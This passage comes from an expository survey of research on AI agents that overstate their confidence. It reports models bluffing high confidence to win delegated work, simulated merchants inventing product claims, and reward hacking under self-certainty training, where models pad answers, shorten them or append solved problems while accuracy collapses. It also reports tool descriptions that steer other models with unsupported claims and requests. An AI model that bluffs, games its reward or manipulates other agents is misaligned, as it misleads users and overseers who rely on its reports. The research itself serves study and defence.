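In the example with a fee of 1, if every agent is strategic and always reports high, a naive user delegates everything and averages 5.6 per task. Honest reports would have given her 7.2, so she loses 1.6. A sophisticated user ignores the reports, works alone and gets 6, which avoids 0.4 of that loss. This 0.4 is exploitation, the loss that comes from trusting too much. The other 1.2 is lost information, because knowing that the agent bluffs doesn't tell her which tasks are easy for it.

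With the measured rates, the naive user lost 68% of what she would have gained by delegating to honest agents, and 71% of that loss was due to lost information. Scepticism could therefore recover about 20% of the potential gain, but no user who had only the reports could recover the other 48% or so. The share of the loss due to lost information rose from 59% when a tenth of agents were honest to 95% when nine-tenths were. When most agents are honest, sceptical and trusting users make nearly the same decisions, so scepticism recovers little of the loss.

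These figures depend heavily on how many agents are able. If all the agents are strategic, a naive user does better than she would alone only when more than 64% of them are able, and she loses 36% of the potential gain even when all of them are. When more than 73% are able, she also does better than a user who knows how often agents bluff but underestimates how able they are and so rejects help worth accepting.

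The 68% is a rough estimate. The researchers measured only the first round and assumed that strategic agents always bluff in the second, which accounts for 66% of the loss. They also assumed that less able agents bluff as often as able ones, although in a smaller test the model bluffed 11 points less when told it was less able. Both assumptions could make the estimate too high. It could also be too low, since the prompt version that harms the user most gives a loss of 85%.

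An exaggerated report can still be informative. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight language models play the adviser in Sobel and Crawford's game. The models mostly stated the true number plus their bias, rather than sending coarse messages. For example, an adviser that wanted the action to be 0.12 higher added about 0.12. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it to recover the truth, so the adviser gains nothing by exaggerating. The results were almost the same whether the prompt stressed honesty or payoff. The reasoning models could often name a correct interval when the prompt told them how many to use, so they seem capable of strategic vagueness but do not use it unprompted. The games lasted one round and involved no reputation.

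The two results are compatible. Adding 0.12 to every confidence score keeps different scores distinct, except near the top of a bounded scale. Hard and easy tasks get the same score when the assistant can only choose between "high" and "low", or when it reports 100% confidence on all of them.

Since a user cannot recover lost information by being sceptical, a remedy has to change what the agent reports or give the user another source. Withholding the fee after a failure would make bluffing less tempting, but the agent in the example would still collect the fee on 30% of its bluffs. With an added fine equal to the fee, the agent would lose an average of 0.4 per bluff and still earn 0.8 on an easy task. This is a crude version of the payments described in the previous section, and it requires a user or platform with the power to impose the fine.

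### Whether reputation restrains language models

The Confidence Game uses a mathematical model of a user who updates her beliefs exactly by Bayes' rule and never delegates just to learn about the agent. Other studies use language models, simulated markets or people instead, and they suggest that reputation restrains an agent only if someone sees its failures and acts on them.

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) had GPT-5.1 play both sides of a market for expert services. Four experts diagnosed the problems of four customers over 16 rounds. The experts could provide a cheap treatment that solved only small problems and charge for an expensive one. Customers could recognise experts who had treated them before in some markets but not others. Recognition slightly reduced overcharging and inadequate treatment in many cases, but it often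 increased unnecessary treatment. Fraud persisted because customers chose mainly by price and did not punish dishonest experts. Reputation had a more consistent benefit in earlier experiments with people. Instructing the model experts to care about fairness or the total benefit to both sides did reduce fraud.

An agent can also fail to recognize that its own exaggeration is losing it business. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated merchants run by language models that wrote their own product listings. Under competitive pressure, the merchants invented attributes, such as waterproofing, in 63% to 80% of listings, although they were told to be honest. The platform could not check these claims and saw only customer complaints, some of them mistaken. To spare honest sellers, it lowered a merchant's rating only for complaint rates above about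 7.5%, and lower ratings reduced sales.

The penalty was up to 4.6 times as heavy for the best-rated merchants as for the worst-rated, because Yang and colleagues reasoned that customers scrutinise trusted sellers less, so each false claim draws fewer complaints. The heavier penalty counters the problem in the Confidence Game, where a good reputation makes bluffing safer. It protected customers by diverting sales from dishonest merchants. But the merchants became markedly more honest only when the researchers added a short note after each fall in rating, asking them to reconsider what might have lost them sales. Stating the reputation rule in the prompt did not have the same effect.

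People have a similar difficulty when they cannot see results. In the four experiments of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance on an AI adviser only if they learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. An agent has even less reason for restraint with such a user than with the formula, because its failures never affect its reputation.

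People can do much better with feedback. Participants in *Learning to Trust* (2026) saw only an AI's stated confidence, guessed whether its answer was correct, and found out immediately. Over repeated rounds they learned to discount an overconfident AI and to give more credit to an underconfident one. The sophisticated user has this skill, which can recover the part of the loss due to exploitation. But the participants received feedback on every answer, whereas someone who delegates only some tasks doesn't find out how the AI would have done on the rest.

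Doula, Herzog and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose building such feedback into the interface. In a pilot with 180 people, they showed users whether each recommendation had been correct and scored their decisions to accept or verify it. Users verified more often and blindly accepted wrong recommendations roughly half as often. The assistant signalled uncertainty in the same way throughout, so the pilot did not test whether a strategic agent would bluff less against better-informed users.

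## Language models trained to raise their own confidence

Arghal and colleagues' model bluffed after a prompt offered it fees, but training can raise a model's confidence without such an offer. Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models to be more certain of their own answers, hoping this would improve the answers. The answers usually did improve at first, but with further training accuracy fell, sometimes to zero, while certainty kept rising.

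Researchers in these experiments calculate certainty from the model's internal probabilities. The model doesn't report this measure, and nobody uses it to assign work. The experiments are still relevant to allocation because a router (a program that sends each task to one of several models) could use a similar measure. They also isolate the effect of training a model on a score, since the models had no work to win and a strategy for winning it can't explain the results.

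In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely in future. In mathematics and programming, the reward usually depends on an answer key or a set of tests, which are expensive to produce and don't exist for many tasks. A model's own certainty takes very little computation to calculate. Models also tend to be less certain about problems they get wrong, so rewarding certainty should favour correct answers on average.

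### Measuring self-certainty

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method of this kind called Intuitor. Its only reward is self-certainty. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely. For a vocabulary of V tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_V, it is

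−(1/V) × [ln(V × p₁) + ln(V × p₂) + … + ln(V × p_V)].

Self-certainty is a form of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The self-certainty of a whole answer is the average over its tokens.

For example, if a model is choosing among four tokens with probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, its self-certainty is −¼ × (ln 2.8 + 3 ln 0.4), or 0.43.

| Probabilities of the four tokens | Self-certainty |
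|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.43 |
| 49%, 49%, 1%, 1% | 1.27 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 2.08 |

A model split evenly between two tokens has a self-certainty of 1.27, about three times that of a model that strongly prefers one token but hasn't ruled out the others. The formula weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so the score depends mostly on how firmly the model rules out unlikely tokens. Self-certainty can therefore be high even when the model is undecided between a right answer and a wrong one. It also grows without limit as the probabilities of unlikely tokens approach zero.

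Because confidence is averaged over the answer's tokens, a model can also raise it by appending very predictable text that doesn't improve the answer. For example, if an answer's tokens average 0.43 and the model appends an equally long passage that averages 2.08, the overall average rises to 1.25.

### Gains from one pass through the data

Zhao and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B (1.5 billion and 3 billion parameters), on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, which come from mathematics competitions. At each step, the model wrote seven answers to each of 128 problems. The reward for an answer was how many standard deviations its self-certainty was above or below the average of the seven answers to that problem. If all seven had become more certain by the same amount, the rewards would not have changed. Training then made the more certain answers more likely.

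The table compares the 3B model before training with two trained versions, one rewarded for correct answers and the other for self-certainty.

| Test | Before training | Correct answers rewarded | Self-certainty rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
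| CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

In mathematics, rewarding the model for certainty produced about three-quarters of the gain that came from training with an answer key. On the programming tests, the certainty reward did better than the answer key, even though the training data contained only mathematics. Training with a random reward made the same model much worse, so training alone does not explain the improvement.

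Some of the gains probably came from better presentation. Before training, the 1.5B model often responded to chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, and it scored 9% on MATH500. After training, it scored 53%. Much of that rise may have come from learning to write readable answers, which is easier than learning mathematics.

The results depended on how training used self-certainty. When Zhao and colleagues maximised it directly, instead of comparing it across answers to the same problem, accuracy rose briefly and then collapsed. Direct optimisation can sharpen the model's probabilities at every token, regardless of the text's content, while a reward based on comparison only favours some of the sampled answers over others.

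In another test, a frozen copy of the original model scored the answers. After about 100 training steps, the model being trained began adding a second, already solved problem to its answers. This raised its score, but the answers became much longer and accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current version of the model scored the answers, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that a scorer that changes with the model prevents the exploit.

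Later work suggests that Intuitor's main runs also benefited from being short, at 58 steps, or about one pass through the problems. In *Two is better than one*, Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) trained models with the same method and data, and almost the same batch size, for up to 340 steps. The 1.5B and 3B models performed best at around steps 40 to 60, close to where the original runs had stopped. By the end, accuracy on GSM8K had fallen to zero for both, and for a 7B model. The test with the frozen scorer used a quarter as many answers per step, so its first 100 steps covered less than half of the training problems.

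### Short answers, repetition and lost accuracy

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares five rewards that need no answer key. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Four rewards use the model's token probabilities. In the fifth, majority voting, the model answers each problem several times and is rewarded for answers that match the most common one.

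| Reward | An easy way to raise it | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | Rule out unlikely tokens more firmly | Gradual decline |
| Majority voting | Give the same answer every time | Gradual decline |
| Probability of the whole answer | Write fewer tokens | Very short answers |
| Low average uncertainty per token | Repeat predictable text | Repetition |
| High average log-probability per token | Repeat predictable text | Repetition |

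Rewarding a model for the probability of its whole answer favours short answers, because that probability is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens. If each token has a 99% probability, a 100-token answer has a probability of 37% and a 500-token answer has a probability of 0.7%. Averaging over the tokens removes this bias but rewards padding. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the model can predict the next repetition almost perfectly, so each repetition raises the average.

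He et al. adjusted four training settings for each reward, and nearly every combination eventually made the model worse. With the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. In the majority-voting runs, the reward kept rising while its agreement with the correct answers fell.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested four certainty rewards on programming. Two of Intuitor's developers worked on the study, which trained a 1.5B model that had already learned to reason at length on 6,753 problems. Between steps 10 and 100, the model's answers shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049, depending on which certainty reward was used. A version rewarded for passing tests still wrote about 5,300 tokens. Self-certainty rose from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2 under the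 certainty rewards, but only to 24.5 under the test reward.

The shorter answers contained far less reasoning, though accuracy fell less than length did. The version rewarded for passing tests solved 15.4% of LiveCodeBench problems at step 100. The best certainty reward reached 16.6% at step 30 and then declined. Self-certainty did worst, falling to 9.3% by step 200, although it had been among the slowest to degrade in He and colleagues' mathematics experiments. In longer runs, however, three of the four rewards produced long answers, close to the limit of 8,192 tokens, with almost no variety in the text.

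Certainty and accuracy diverged most sharply when Lu, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on MATH with Intuitor's reward (*Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, 2026). Between steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5, while accuracy on held-out MATH problems fell from 73.4% to zero. Accuracy also fell to zero for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as its self-certainty rose from 33.3 to 36.0. The drop was smaller in another of their comparisons, where Intuitor's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 62.7%.

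One example shows how a more certain answer can be worse. The model was asked to add up the divisors of 284, excluding 284 itself. The best saved version of the model listed 1, 2, 4, 71 and 142 and correctly got 220. The final version calculated that half of 284 is 142 but left 142 off its list and got 78. It then checked the incomplete list several times without noticing the omission. Its answer was about a third longer than the best version's, and its self-certainty was 101.6, compared with 93.7.

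### Why accuracy rises before it falls

He et al. explain the pattern as sharpening, in which training strengthens whatever the model already prefers. They work this out for majority voting, where each round of training multiplies the odds of the most common answer. Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer to a problem 40% of the time and the right answer 35% of the time, and each round triples the odds of the more common one. Over three rounds, the wrong answer's share rises to 67%, then 86%, then 95%, while the right answer's falls to about 3%. If the 40% answer had been right, the same process would have raised accuracy to 95%.

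The model provably ends up always giving the answer that was most common at the start, as long as that answer stays the most common and each step makes it more likely. Real training steps move only part of the way towards the formula's limit for one round.

An experiment with single problems supports this account. He and colleagues trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, rewarding it for a high average log-probability. For 22 of them, the model became more certain of its original answer. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. But when they trained the model on six problems where its most rewarded answer was usually wrong, it learned to solve two problems it had not trained on. Early gains therefore don't require the model to answer its training problems correctly.

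Lu and colleagues constructed a simple case in which accuracy must rise and then fall. A model begins its answer with B, C or W, and only C leads to a correct answer. The model is least certain of what to write next after B, more certain after C, and most certain after W. At first it rarely chooses W. Their formulas give the following shares as training continues.

| Stage of training | B (wrong) | C (correct) | W (wrong, most certain) |
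|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Highest accuracy | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| Later | 2% | 25% | 73% |
| Later still | 0% | 4% | 95% |

At first, training mainly moves the model from B to C, so certainty and accuracy rise together. Later it moves the model from C to W, and accuracy falls towards zero while certainty grows without limit. The result holds even though the reward, like Intuitor's, compares answers to the same problem, so relative rewards are not enough to prevent collapse. The proof omits the penalty Intuitor uses to keep the model close to its original version. In the experiments, such a penalty often slowed the collapse but did not reliably stop it.

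This is an extremal failure in the sense of Manheim and Garrabrant. Among the 99% of answers that begin with B or C, more certain answers are more likely to be correct. The relation fails only for the most certain kind of answer, which is rare until training makes it common.

The shortened answers, the repetition and the extra solved problem are mainly causal failures, because they raise the score without making the answer more likely to be correct. The failure is also partly regressional, because the most certain of seven answers is sometimes wrong by chance. An allocator that picks one answer makes that mistake once, but training makes the wrong answer more common, so the next round is likely to reward it again. No adversary is involved. Joarder and colleagues describe the rise and fall as an instance of Goodhart's law. The model is overconfident whether or not work is at stake, so comparing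 its scores in the two cases would not reveal the problem, but checking its answers would.

### Predicting how long the signal lasts

The best predictor in these experiments is how well a model's certainty matches its correctness before training. He et al. measure this indirectly by training a model with majority voting until fewer than 1% of its rewards agree with the correct answers. They call that point the model collapse step.

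Among seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more from ordinary training on checked answers. With settings chosen to speed up the failure, the models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps. Testing all seven this way used less than a fifth as much text as full training runs on them. The collapse step predicted the gains better than a common alternative, how often at least one of many attempts is correct. However, seven models from three families are a small sample.

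He and colleagues also say the test needs no answer key. But its definition depends on whether the rewards match the correct answers, which can't be checked without a key. A developer without one would have to rely on a substitute, such as a sudden change in answer length, which varies with the reward and the settings.

Earlier training also affects when a model collapses. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while a version that had first learned from worked examples improved for a while and collapsed later. Among the Qwen models, a version trained on examples of long reasoning kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout, while the base version dropped to nearly zero by step 200. The base models began with more varied output, so a lack of variety does not explain why they collapsed sooner.

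Whether a model collapses also depends on the size of the training set. When He and colleagues trained models for 600 steps, those trained on 128 problems or fewer remained stable, while those trained on 512 or more collapsed. In one run with 32 problems, the model's most common answers were almost all wrong at the start, yet its accuracy on two other mathematics tests still improved. He and colleagues think that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing much else. The 32-problem run moved the model about half as far from its original version as the 512-problem run did, which fits this explanation.

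They therefore recommend these rewards for adapting a model to a small, specific set of tasks. In Jin and colleagues' programming tests, however, training on a set of 279 problems delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The score of the model trained on self-certainty fell from 16% to 10% on its own training problems.

### What a router would see

Kang, Zhao and Song proposed self-certainty before Intuitor, as a way to choose the best of several answers from one model. This method selects answers by confidence but doesn't assign work. A router would compare different models, usually before they had finished the task.

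None of the five studies tests whether a model trained on its own certainty misleads a router. The closest evidence is about how well certainty separates right answers from wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues found that self-certainty separated them better after Intuitor training than after training on correct answers. But Jin and colleagues found that after 105 steps, certainty had risen for both right and wrong programs and separated them less well than in the model trained on test results. The first result comes from mathematics and the second from programming, so the longer training may not be the only reason they differ.

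A router that favoured higher average self-certainty would choose Lu and colleagues' Qwen model at step 80, which solved none of the held-out problems, over the same model at step 30, which solved 73% of them. This comparison uses averages from training, whereas a real router would evaluate each task separately.

Comparing different models would be even harder, because the scale of self-certainty depends on a model's vocabulary and on the sampling temperature, which controls how much a model favours its most likely tokens. Lowering the temperature raises self-certainty without changing which token is most likely. A router would need to use checked results to convert the scores into success rates, as the Agora auction does with stated confidence, and repeat the conversion whenever a developer retrained a model.

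Most of the allocation systems described earlier have a model report its confidence in words or numbers. The five studies did not measure whether training on internal certainty also raises this reported confidence, so the effect of such training on these systems is unknown.

### Combining signals and filtering answers

Joarder and colleagues tried to prevent collapse by rewarding the model both for self-certainty and for how many of its answers to the same problem agreed. They scaled the two rewards separately so that neither would dominate.

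Used alone, each reward failed in a different way. In the 1.5B model, self-certainty led to stock answers of about 100 tokens. Agreement led to long answers that tended to end in the same result, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.8% to zero within 20 steps. With both rewards, accuracy stayed between 65% and 73% until step 200, then fell from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260. The combination blocked the easiest exploits, but both signals come from the same model and tend to reward answers to which it already assigns high probability.

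Joarder and colleagues then added a penalty for large changes to the 2% of tokens that contributed most to the loss of variety. With this penalty, the 1.5B model kept 89% of its peak GSM8K accuracy at step 340, compared with 98% for a model trained on correct answers. The penalty also worked in three other models and over a wide range of strengths. Each result comes from a single run, and the researchers claim only that the method resists collapse over the training lengths they tested.

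Lu and colleagues kept self-certainty as the only signal but made it harder for a model to raise its score with a few very certain passages. They rank the tokens in each answer by certainty and compare answers at ten points along the ranking. An answer beats another if it is more certain at eight or more of the ten points, and it earns a reward if it beats at least three-quarters of the others. They ignore answers shorter than 550 tokens, which removes the incentive to write extremely brief ones.

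By the end of training, Qwen3-1.7B's average score across 12 mathematics and science tests had risen from 39.2% to 45.3%. Intuitor's best saved version averaged 43.5%. Simpler changes did not prevent collapse. When Lu and colleagues rewarded the two most certain answers out of eight, accuracy on MATH peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%. When they discarded 40% of the answers at random, it ended at 15.1%. Their own method did not collapse during the 115 steps of training, but that is too short to rule out a later decline.

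### Stopping before the collapse

A developer can also train briefly with the certainty reward and then switch to rewarding correct answers. Zhao and colleagues trained the 3B model for one pass with Intuitor, then one pass with an answer key. It scored 67.2% on MATH500, compared with 64.4% after two passes with the answer key. Mixing the two rewards throughout training gave no such benefit.

Jin and colleagues found that training a model on self-certainty before training it on test results did not improve its programming, but a short first stage did no harm. After 50 steps on self-certainty and 40 on test results, the model solved 15.1% of the problems, about the same as one trained only on test results. When they switched after 105 steps, it solved only 12.0%. Models first trained on two of the other certainty rewards recovered almost fully from an equally late switch, so the damage is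 not always permanent.

Knowing when to stop training usually requires some checked answers, because the reward doesn't show when accuracy begins to fall. A developer could hold back a small set of problems with known answers and stop when the model's accuracy on them starts to drop. This requires far fewer answers than training the model on known answers would.

Another option is to have the model check its own work on tasks where checking is easier than solving. He et al. tested this on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote a solution and then judged whether it was correct, and its verdict served as the reward. The verdicts became less accurate around step 200 as the model learned to exploit them, but their accuracy then recovered, and performance kept improving. The basic 1.7B model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while a version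 trained to follow instructions succeeded with both. The verdict is still a self-report, but the model has to examine a particular solution to give it, and arithmetic leaves little room for interpretation.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Two studies from 2025 trained models to state their confidence and compared it with checked answers. *Rewarding Doubt*, by Stangel and colleagues, used a logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule that penalises confident errors very heavily. *Beyond Binary Rewards*, by Damani and colleagues, gave the model 1 point for a correct answer and then subtracted the Brier score of its stated confidence.

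Without the point for correctness, training could favor answers that are sure to be wrong. Suppose a model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the only reward is a low Brier score, its expected loss is 0.24 when it gives that answer and honestly states 60%, but zero when it gives an answer sure to be wrong and states 0%. Oesterheld and Conitzer's expert had the same reason to recommend a sure failure.

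With the extra point, an honest model that has a probability b of being right expects a reward of

b − b(1 − b) = b².

Suppose a model gets one point for a correct answer, minus the squared error of its stated confidence. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then averages 0.36 if the model states that confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence scores zero. The reward is highest when the model gives the answer it thinks most likely to be right and states its true confidence. Damani and colleagues proved that other proper scores also work if they are bounded. A logarithmic score is unbounded, and with one point for correctness, the 60% answer would average about −0.07, so a deliberately wrong answer would score higher. Training can avoid this problem by keeping the answer fixed and scoring only the confidence.

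Damani and colleagues found that their reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy, while the usual reward for correct answers made calibration worse. The usual reward gives a hesitant error the same score as a confident one. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* extends the idea to longer tasks with step-by-step forecasts.

This approach requires checked answers, which the certainty rewards were meant to make unnecessary. As with any proper score, the model also has less incentive to be honest if training rewards it for winning work.

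## Tools and agents that describe themselves in open registries

Most of the agents described so far gave a new score for each task, but a company that offers a tool or an agent to the public writes one description in advance. Other people's agents read it when they choose what to use. The description has to cover both easy and hard tasks, and the company usually gains when more agents choose its product.

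Two open protocols define how tools and agents describe themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects language models to tools such as a database search or a weather service. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in 2025, lets one agent hand work to another.

### What the descriptions contain

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a tool's provider runs a server. The application that hosts the language model requests a list of tools from the server and passes it to the model, which picks a tool and fills in the inputs. In the current specification, *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each tool has a name, a written description and a formal definition of its inputs. The provider can add a display title, icons, a definition of the output and annotations.

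*Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) explains that the annotations cover side effects, indicating whether a tool only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call is harmless and whether the tool reaches outside its local environment. No field gives the tool's success rate. The specification requires applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

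Under A2A, an agent's provider publishes an agent card, a small file at a standard address on the provider's website. A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* also describes registries, which collect cards from many providers. IETF's *AI Agent Discovery* (2026) explains that an agent can look for help before it starts a task, or partway through if it finds it needs it. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a card must include a name, a description, a version number, the technical details needed to contact the agent, and a list of skills, each with its own name, description and tags.

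Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines skills as behaviours that the agent is "likely to succeed at", but the agent's card has no field for how likely. The card may carry a digital signature, which shows who issued it and that nobody has changed it since, but a provider can still sign a false description. *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, from specification.website, covers a newer type of catalogue and warns that checking a signature is circular, and so doesn't prove origin, if whoever can alter the catalogue can also alter the key used to check it.

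Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, says that both protocols leave out how often an agent succeeds, which inputs make it less reliable, what evidence supports its claims and when those claims expire. A reliable provider and an unreliable one can therefore publish the same description.

### Rewording a tool's description

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much the wording of a tool's description alone matters. They took 258 requests from a tool-use benchmark, each with one suitable tool, and added a second copy of the tool that worked identically but had an edited description. The model could call either copy or both.

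The order of the tools also had a large effect. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, while Qwen2.5-7B never correctly used the second. The researchers therefore ran every request in both orders. The table gives the ratio of correct uses of the edited tool to correct uses of the original.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
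|---|---|---|
| Claim to be the most effective tool for the purpose | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Request to call the tool whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Both of these | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Claim of active maintenance | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Longer description | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Claim that OpenAI trusts the tool | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Claim of over 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| More professional tone | 1.1 | 1.0 |
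| Several edits combined | 12.2 | 11.2 |

An unsupported claim of quality more than tripled a tool's use. Part of the larger effects may come from models following instructions rather than accepting claims about quality, because a request to call the tool whenever possible gives no information about how well it works.

The two tools were identical, so nobody got worse results, and the models handled about as many requests correctly as before. The edits only affected which of two equally good tools the models chose, so the experiment does not show how much worse a tool with an exaggerated description could be before models stopped choosing it. But the sentence takes almost no effort to add, and a rival that leaves it out loses most of its calls. Honest providers then have the same reason to exaggerate as the ten honest agents had when the eleventh joined them.

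Faghih and colleagues then tested the edits against each other on ten models. On average, a tool with both the quality claim and the request was used correctly in 81.8% of cases, compared with 7.3% for the original. Its advantage varied widely by model. With OpenAI's o4-mini, it had 17 times as many correct uses as all the other descriptions combined. The ratio was about 7 with Qwen2.5-7B, 3 with GPT-4.1 and 2 with ToolACE-2-8B, a small model built for tool use.

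The most easily swayed model, o4-mini, was also the one known for step-by-step reasoning. The researchers suggest that reasoning may amplify such preferences, but one model is weak evidence. Adding more claims did not always help. With o4-mini, the combined description beat the original by only 45.4% to 37.8%, even though it included a sentence that, when used alone, had reduced the original's use to zero. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ratios may not hold for current models.

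### False credentials in a simulated market

A model that can ask questions before it chooses has more information than one that only reads descriptions. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, where agents could ask such questions. Some agents bought on behalf of customers, and others represented restaurants or contractors. A customer might want two particular dishes and live music, and was satisfied only if the business offered everything on the list. The customer's agent searched for businesses, read their descriptions, asked them questions, received priced proposals and paid for one. It was instructed to meet all the requirements at the lowest price.

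In one experiment, businesses put false claims in their descriptions. Some invented credentials, such as a listing in the Michelin restaurant guide. Others invented reviews or claimed more than 50,000 satisfied customers.

| Model acting for the customer | Effect of false credentials and popularity claims |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little |
| GPT-4o | Payments to the dishonest businesses rose |
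| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Payments rose, and these models were especially vulnerable |
| Qwen3-14B | Too few completed purchases to judge |

GPT-4.1's results in the market and in the tool experiment are closer than they seem, although it looks far more resistant in the market. The market claims resemble the tool experiment's claims about OpenAI's trust and 100,000 users, which raised a tool's use by only about 30% with GPT-4.1. The customer's agent also had better information, because it could ask about the menu and compare prices. And the false claims concerned things the customer had not asked for, so an agent could ignore them without serving the customer any worse. A harder test would be a restaurant that falsely claimed to have something the customer had asked for, such as live music.

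In another experiment, all the models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time and rarely taking the third. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold for GPT-4.1 with contractors (60% against 13.3%). Even Sonnet 4.5, the model least affected by false claims, took the first proposal every time in some conditions.

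The researchers describe this as speed outweighing quality, but the ratio compares early proposals with late ones. It does not measure how much quality a customer would give up for a fast reply. Still, an agent that accepts the first offer can't reward a better one that comes later. When agents choose this way, a business gains more from replying faster than from an honest improvement or a false award.

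When the list of search results grew from 3 businesses to 100, the customers' total benefit (the value of what they bought minus the price) fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Bansal and colleagues think a longer list leads an agent to contact more unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers.

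### The market for lemons

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof used the example of used cars to describe what can happen when buyers cannot tell good products from bad. Buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find this too low and keep them, so the average quality falls, buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

Mittal applies the argument to agents that advertise their skills. Suppose, using his figures, that half the agents in a registry succeed at 92% of tasks and the other half at 55%. A completed task is worth $1, and callers pay what they expect to get. If every agent publishes the same claim, callers expect the average success rate of 73.5% and pay every agent 73.5 cents per task.

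Suppose too that a provider must spend an extra 10 cents per task on a better model and more testing to be reliable. A provider that stops spending this money still gets 73.5 cents, because one agent hardly changes the average. Each provider therefore does better by stopping. If they all stop, the success rate falls to 55% and the price to 55 cents. Callers would have paid 10 cents more for an improvement worth 37 cents, but no provider could prove that it offered one. A reliable provider that could earn 80 cents elsewhere would leave the registry, which would also lower the average success rate and the price paid to those that remain.

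The descriptions fail here because they are cheap talk, like the assistant's report to its user. Mittal's remedy is a credential that costs more to fake than to earn. Let g be the gain from passing as reliable, which is 37 cents per task in the example. Let h be what the credential costs a reliable provider, and h + c what it costs an unreliable one. Reliable providers get the credential and unreliable ones do not if

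h ≤ g and h + c > g.

If h is 5 cents, c must be more than 32 cents so that overclaiming costs more than it gains. Providers then have a reason to become reliable as long as doing so costs less than g − h, or 32 cents per task.

Mittal's paper is conceptual and reports no new measurements. In its small simulation, overclaiming collapses once its cost exceeds a threshold, g. However, Mittal chose the reliabilities and the behaviour of the providers himself, and he says the results are not evidence about real systems.

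The argument also depends on callers knowing nothing about an agent except its description. A caller that remembers past results, or knows the company behind an agent, has a reason to pay some providers more than others, so a market with such callers may not collapse completely.

Mittal describes the typical failure as an agent that overstates its ability by mistake and gives a fluent wrong answer. But his condition for separating reliable agents from unreliable ones assumes that each provider knows how reliable its agent is and weighs what it would lose by pretending. A penalty will not deter a provider that believes its own claim. A test still helps, because the agent fails it whatever its provider believes.

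Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, found little deliberate overclaiming by language models. Two models attempted 60 short tasks, some with a prompt saying that their bonus and continued employment depended on demonstrating success. Their claimed success rate never exceeded their true rate by more than 1.7 percentage points. Su expects more overclaiming in longer work where the agent controls its own reporting. The result also has limited bearing on registries, where the provider can write the description and, unlike the model, earns real money from it.

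### Errors that compound

An overstated description does more damage when agents delegate to other agents. Mittal imagines an agent reviewing a contract. It asks a second agent to extract the obligations, which asks a third to summarise the clauses, which asks a fourth to resolve the cross-references. If each of the three helpers is right 85% of the time, their errors are independent and any error spoils the result, the final answer is right with a probability of

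0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.614,

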